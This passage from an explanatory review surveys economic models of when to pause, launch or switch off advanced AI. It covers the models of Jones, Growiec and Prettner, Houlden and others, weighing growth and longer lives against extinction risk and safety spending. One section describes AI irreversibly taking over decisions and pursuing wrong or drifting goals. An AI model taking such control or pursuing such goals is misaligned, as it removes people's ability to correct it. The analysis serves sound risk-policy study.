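Lifland and colleagues fear that an international ban would leave idle chips as "dry tinder". Any long pause carries the same risk, and methods would also improve in the meantime. Bostrom lists the explosive advance that could follow as one way a pause could backfire, and adds that people would have had less practice living with weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until superintelligence could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could then control who built it.

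Gan's equations show how much of a delay could disappear in this way. Suppose the laboratory stops for a year at the start of the scenario and then puts half its computing power back into capability research. Because it now has four times as many chips, the work takes about 11 months after the restart instead of 18. The final system arrives only about five months late, and people have less time to react to each advance.

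The reply is that the extra chips can go to safety instead. They make learn-then-replay work, because the laboratory can keep to its old pace with a small share of its computing power and use the rest for protection. But somebody would have to enforce the old pace after the pause, when every company has the means and a strong reason to go faster, so a rule that simply expires would not be enough.

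Gan finds a case in which the sudden restart helps. If safety research achieves nothing, a year-long pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory then moves quickly through the stages at which its systems are most dangerous to operate. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. This result assumes that advancing quickly from one system to the next is no more dangerous in total than advancing slowly, which is doubtful for AI, and Gan accepts that the result could reverse.

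The objection matters little for short pauses like OpenAI's, because a company whose computing power doubles every six months gains only about 5 percent in a fortnight. It matters a great deal over the decades that Binder's rule can recommend. If better chips and methods halved the cost of a $10 billion training run every year, the same run would cost about $19 after 29 years. If the cost halved only every three years, the run would cost about $12 million, which many companies and some individuals could afford.

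Waiting therefore has a cost that Binder's model leaves out, the chance that somebody less careful launches first. Let u be the yearly chance of this and q the risk that such a launch ends in catastrophe. The careful developers should then stop waiting when

p = (h + u × q)/(h + r + u)

If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and h is 0.1 percent, the best wait is 29 years. Adding a 1 percent chance each year of a careless launch that carries a 50 percent risk shortens the best wait to about 13 years. If that chance is 5 percent a year, the best wait is less than two years.

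## How much risk growth and longer lives are worth

The launch dates worked out so far were chosen either for humanity's survival or for longer lives. Superintelligence could also make people much richer, and economists have asked how large a risk of extinction that wealth would justify.

### When to switch off a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that later appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), imagines a planner who can switch on an AI and later switch it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows quickly, but each year brings a constant chance that everyone dies. After T years,

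consumption = today's consumption × exp(gT)

chance of survival = exp(−δT)

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly extinction risk. To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then stay at the same level of consumption forever.

The best time to stop depends on how much people value being alive compared with having more to spend. Economists often value an American life at about $10 million, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. Call this multiple v. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g, at the price of a chance δ of losing something worth v times consumption. The planner should therefore stop when

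v = g/δ

Jones sets g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1, three-quarters if γ is 2 and seven-eighths if γ is 3.

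| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a γ of 1.5, which is close to many estimates, the same formula gives about eight years and a risk of 8 percent. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values, because g/δ is then 5 and v is already 6. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the table shows only how the answer changes with γ.

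Rich and poor people should also disagree about the gamble. Suppose γ is 2 and δ is 2 percent. Someone with average American consumption would refuse to start the AI, while someone with half as much would want it to run for about five years, at a total risk of 10 percent, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, a planner chooses once between adopting AI and never having it. Adoption carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk at which the planner would adopt AI.

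| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows because, when γ is above 1, consumption can raise the value of a year of life only up to a limit. If γ is 2 and a year at today's consumption is worth 6, a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. That gain alone would justify a risk of one in seven. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of it, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 percent a year would be "just as good as a singularity".

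Longer life has no such limit in the model. A second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting, and a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI. Mortality and extinction risk are therefore in the same units, and a reduction in one can directly offset an increase in the other. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and another 1 percent of people die of ordinary causes, so future welfare loses 2 percent of its weight each year. Halving mortality reduces this to 1.5 percent, which makes the whole future a third more valuable. This alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction, since three-quarters of the larger amount equals the original. Bostrom's launch-date model produces high thresholds for the same reason.

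Like Bostrom's, this model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and a planner who shared their view would accept less risk.

### A much stricter planner

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)* (revised April 2026). They study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their account, growth explodes only if AI also takes over the important decisions, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow everything down. They expect this takeover to be irreversible.

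Catastrophe can then happen in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may have good goals that it fails to correct when circumstances change. An AI might, for example, provide everything people asked for while its factories slowly released a pollutant whose danger nobody had recognised. People might also come to depend on an AI that one day stops working. The total probability is

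p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that initially good goals later go wrong and stay wrong. If each is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner present such figures only as illustrations and do not try to predict the real risk.

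They ask instead how much risk a planner would accept. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept, and the minimum time humanity would have to survive for the planner to accept AI that was certain to destroy it eventually.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Shortest acceptable time before certain extinction |
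|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They consider 1.5 realistic, so their planner would reject transformative AI if the immediate risk were above 0.28 percent. If the danger kept growing with consumption, the planner would reject transformative AI at any risk they could measure.

These thresholds are so low mainly because the model values life so highly. It sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, compared with 6 in Jones's model. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, and nobody behaves as if that were true. Replacing 430 with Jones's 6, and changing nothing else, raises the threshold from 0.28 to about 16 percent. So 0.28 percent is not a good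 estimate of the risk society should accept. The more reliable finding, which both models share, is that the acceptable risk falls steeply as γ rises if AI brings only wealth.

The last column of the table also shows how little the distant future counts in this model. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after 196 years has only about 0.28 percent of the total weight. By contrast, a planner who cared equally about all generations would not accept certain extinction after 196 years, or after any other fixed period, in return for faster growth.

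### Now, later or never

In Jones's second model, a planner who cares more about future generations is more cautious about AI only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. In that case, with a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the discount rate until the distant future counts for much more lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

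The reason is that every future generation would also live longer. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and the planner does not discount at all. Doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who wants the most years of good life would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve it.

But these calculations compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people can adopt it later, most future generations get the longer lives anyway. Suppose humanity will last a million years. Refusing AI forever gives up half of all the life that could have been lived, while waiting a century gives up only 0.005 percent. To avoid that wait, the planner in Jones's example should accept only about 0.005 percentage points of extra risk. The result therefore does not support haste, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait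 until the risk is lower.

"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (Houlden, 2024) adds waiting to Jones's first model. It also assumes the economy grows by 2 percent a year when the AI is off, since people would still invent things without it, and this makes AI less attractive. With γ just above 1, a growth rate of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the optimal length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15.

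Houlden then supposes that safety research during a six-month pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and that AI raises growth to 30 percent. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it delays the growth. The pause helps when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The effects range from a loss of about 0.4 percent of the value of the future to a gain of 3.27 percent.

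When the planner could choose the length of the pause, Houlden at first found that no pause was worthwhile if γ was 2 or 3. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because the code had settled on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. A new version did find worthwhile pauses. With a γ of 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a risk that falls by about a tenth for each year of waiting, the equations give a best pause of about 14 years. That pause would improve the value of the future by only about 1 percent, but it overturns the original conclusion for that case.

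### Conditions the planner takes for granted

Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner include any extinction risk in the world without AI. Including such a risk strengthens the case for AI if AI would remove it. With a γ of 2, growth of 10 percent and no change in mortality, Jones's threshold is 4.9 percent. If AI also removed a background risk of 0.04 percent a year, the experts' figure in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the threshold would rise to 6.8 percent. But Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could instead increase other dangers, for example by designing pathogens.

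Jones's first planner can also stop the AI at exactly the right moment. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, stopping after 4.5 years makes people about 1.4 percent better off than never starting. If the AI runs for more than about ten years, they are worse off than if it had never started. The planner should therefore start the AI only if confident of being able to stop it. This is a serious problem if Growiec and Prettner are right that the fastest growth requires people to give up control.

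A series of decisions can also be much more dangerous than any one of them. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* warns that a society that keeps taking very large gambles will eventually be ruined. If a planner accepted a 30 percent risk at each of five stages of AI development, humanity's chance of surviving all five would be only 17 percent. The post also considers a case in which AI doubles annual population growth from 1 to 2 percent. The acceptable risk is then 52 percent if twice as many people are twice as valuable, but it can be as low as 8 percent if each additional person adds less value than the last.

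Finally, AI may bring smaller benefits than the models assume. Jones deliberately chose a generous growth rate of 10 percent, compared with the American average of about 2 percent over the past 150 years. Growiec and Prettner base their much higher rate on past growth in computing power, and assume that energy and other physical limits will not restrict economic growth.

The assumption about mortality matters more. With a γ of 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's threshold rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if AI would halve mortality. If AI has only a one in ten chance of doing so, the threshold is 8 percent. If medicine would halve mortality without superintelligence, the threshold is 4.3 percent.

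### How much to spend on safety

If nobody can stop AI, a government can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on this is worthwhile in most of the cases it considers, even when it gives no weight to future generations.

Jones starts from the dollar value that American agencies put on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. As a rough comparison, Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic by limiting their activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. Jones does not claim that they chose the right amount.

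In his main example, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP. Giving weight to as many future people as are now alive raises the best amount in the main example to 29.5 percent.

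Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how effectively spending reduces the risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

Nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy, so the 15.8 percent figure is only as reliable as the guess about effectiveness behind it. Money may also be slow to help if too few researchers know how to use it. A much smaller programme is easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, was straightforward to justify. For comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

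Growiec and Prettner estimate that safety is worth much more. Even with a γ of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Because the economy in that example grows by 30 percent a year, this sacrifice would set people back by only about seven years.

An AI company has much less reason than a planner to spend this money, because it pays the full cost of its precautions while most of the people those precautions protect are not its customers or shareholders. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would make companies pay something for the risk they impose on everyone else, whether or not they agreed to slow down.
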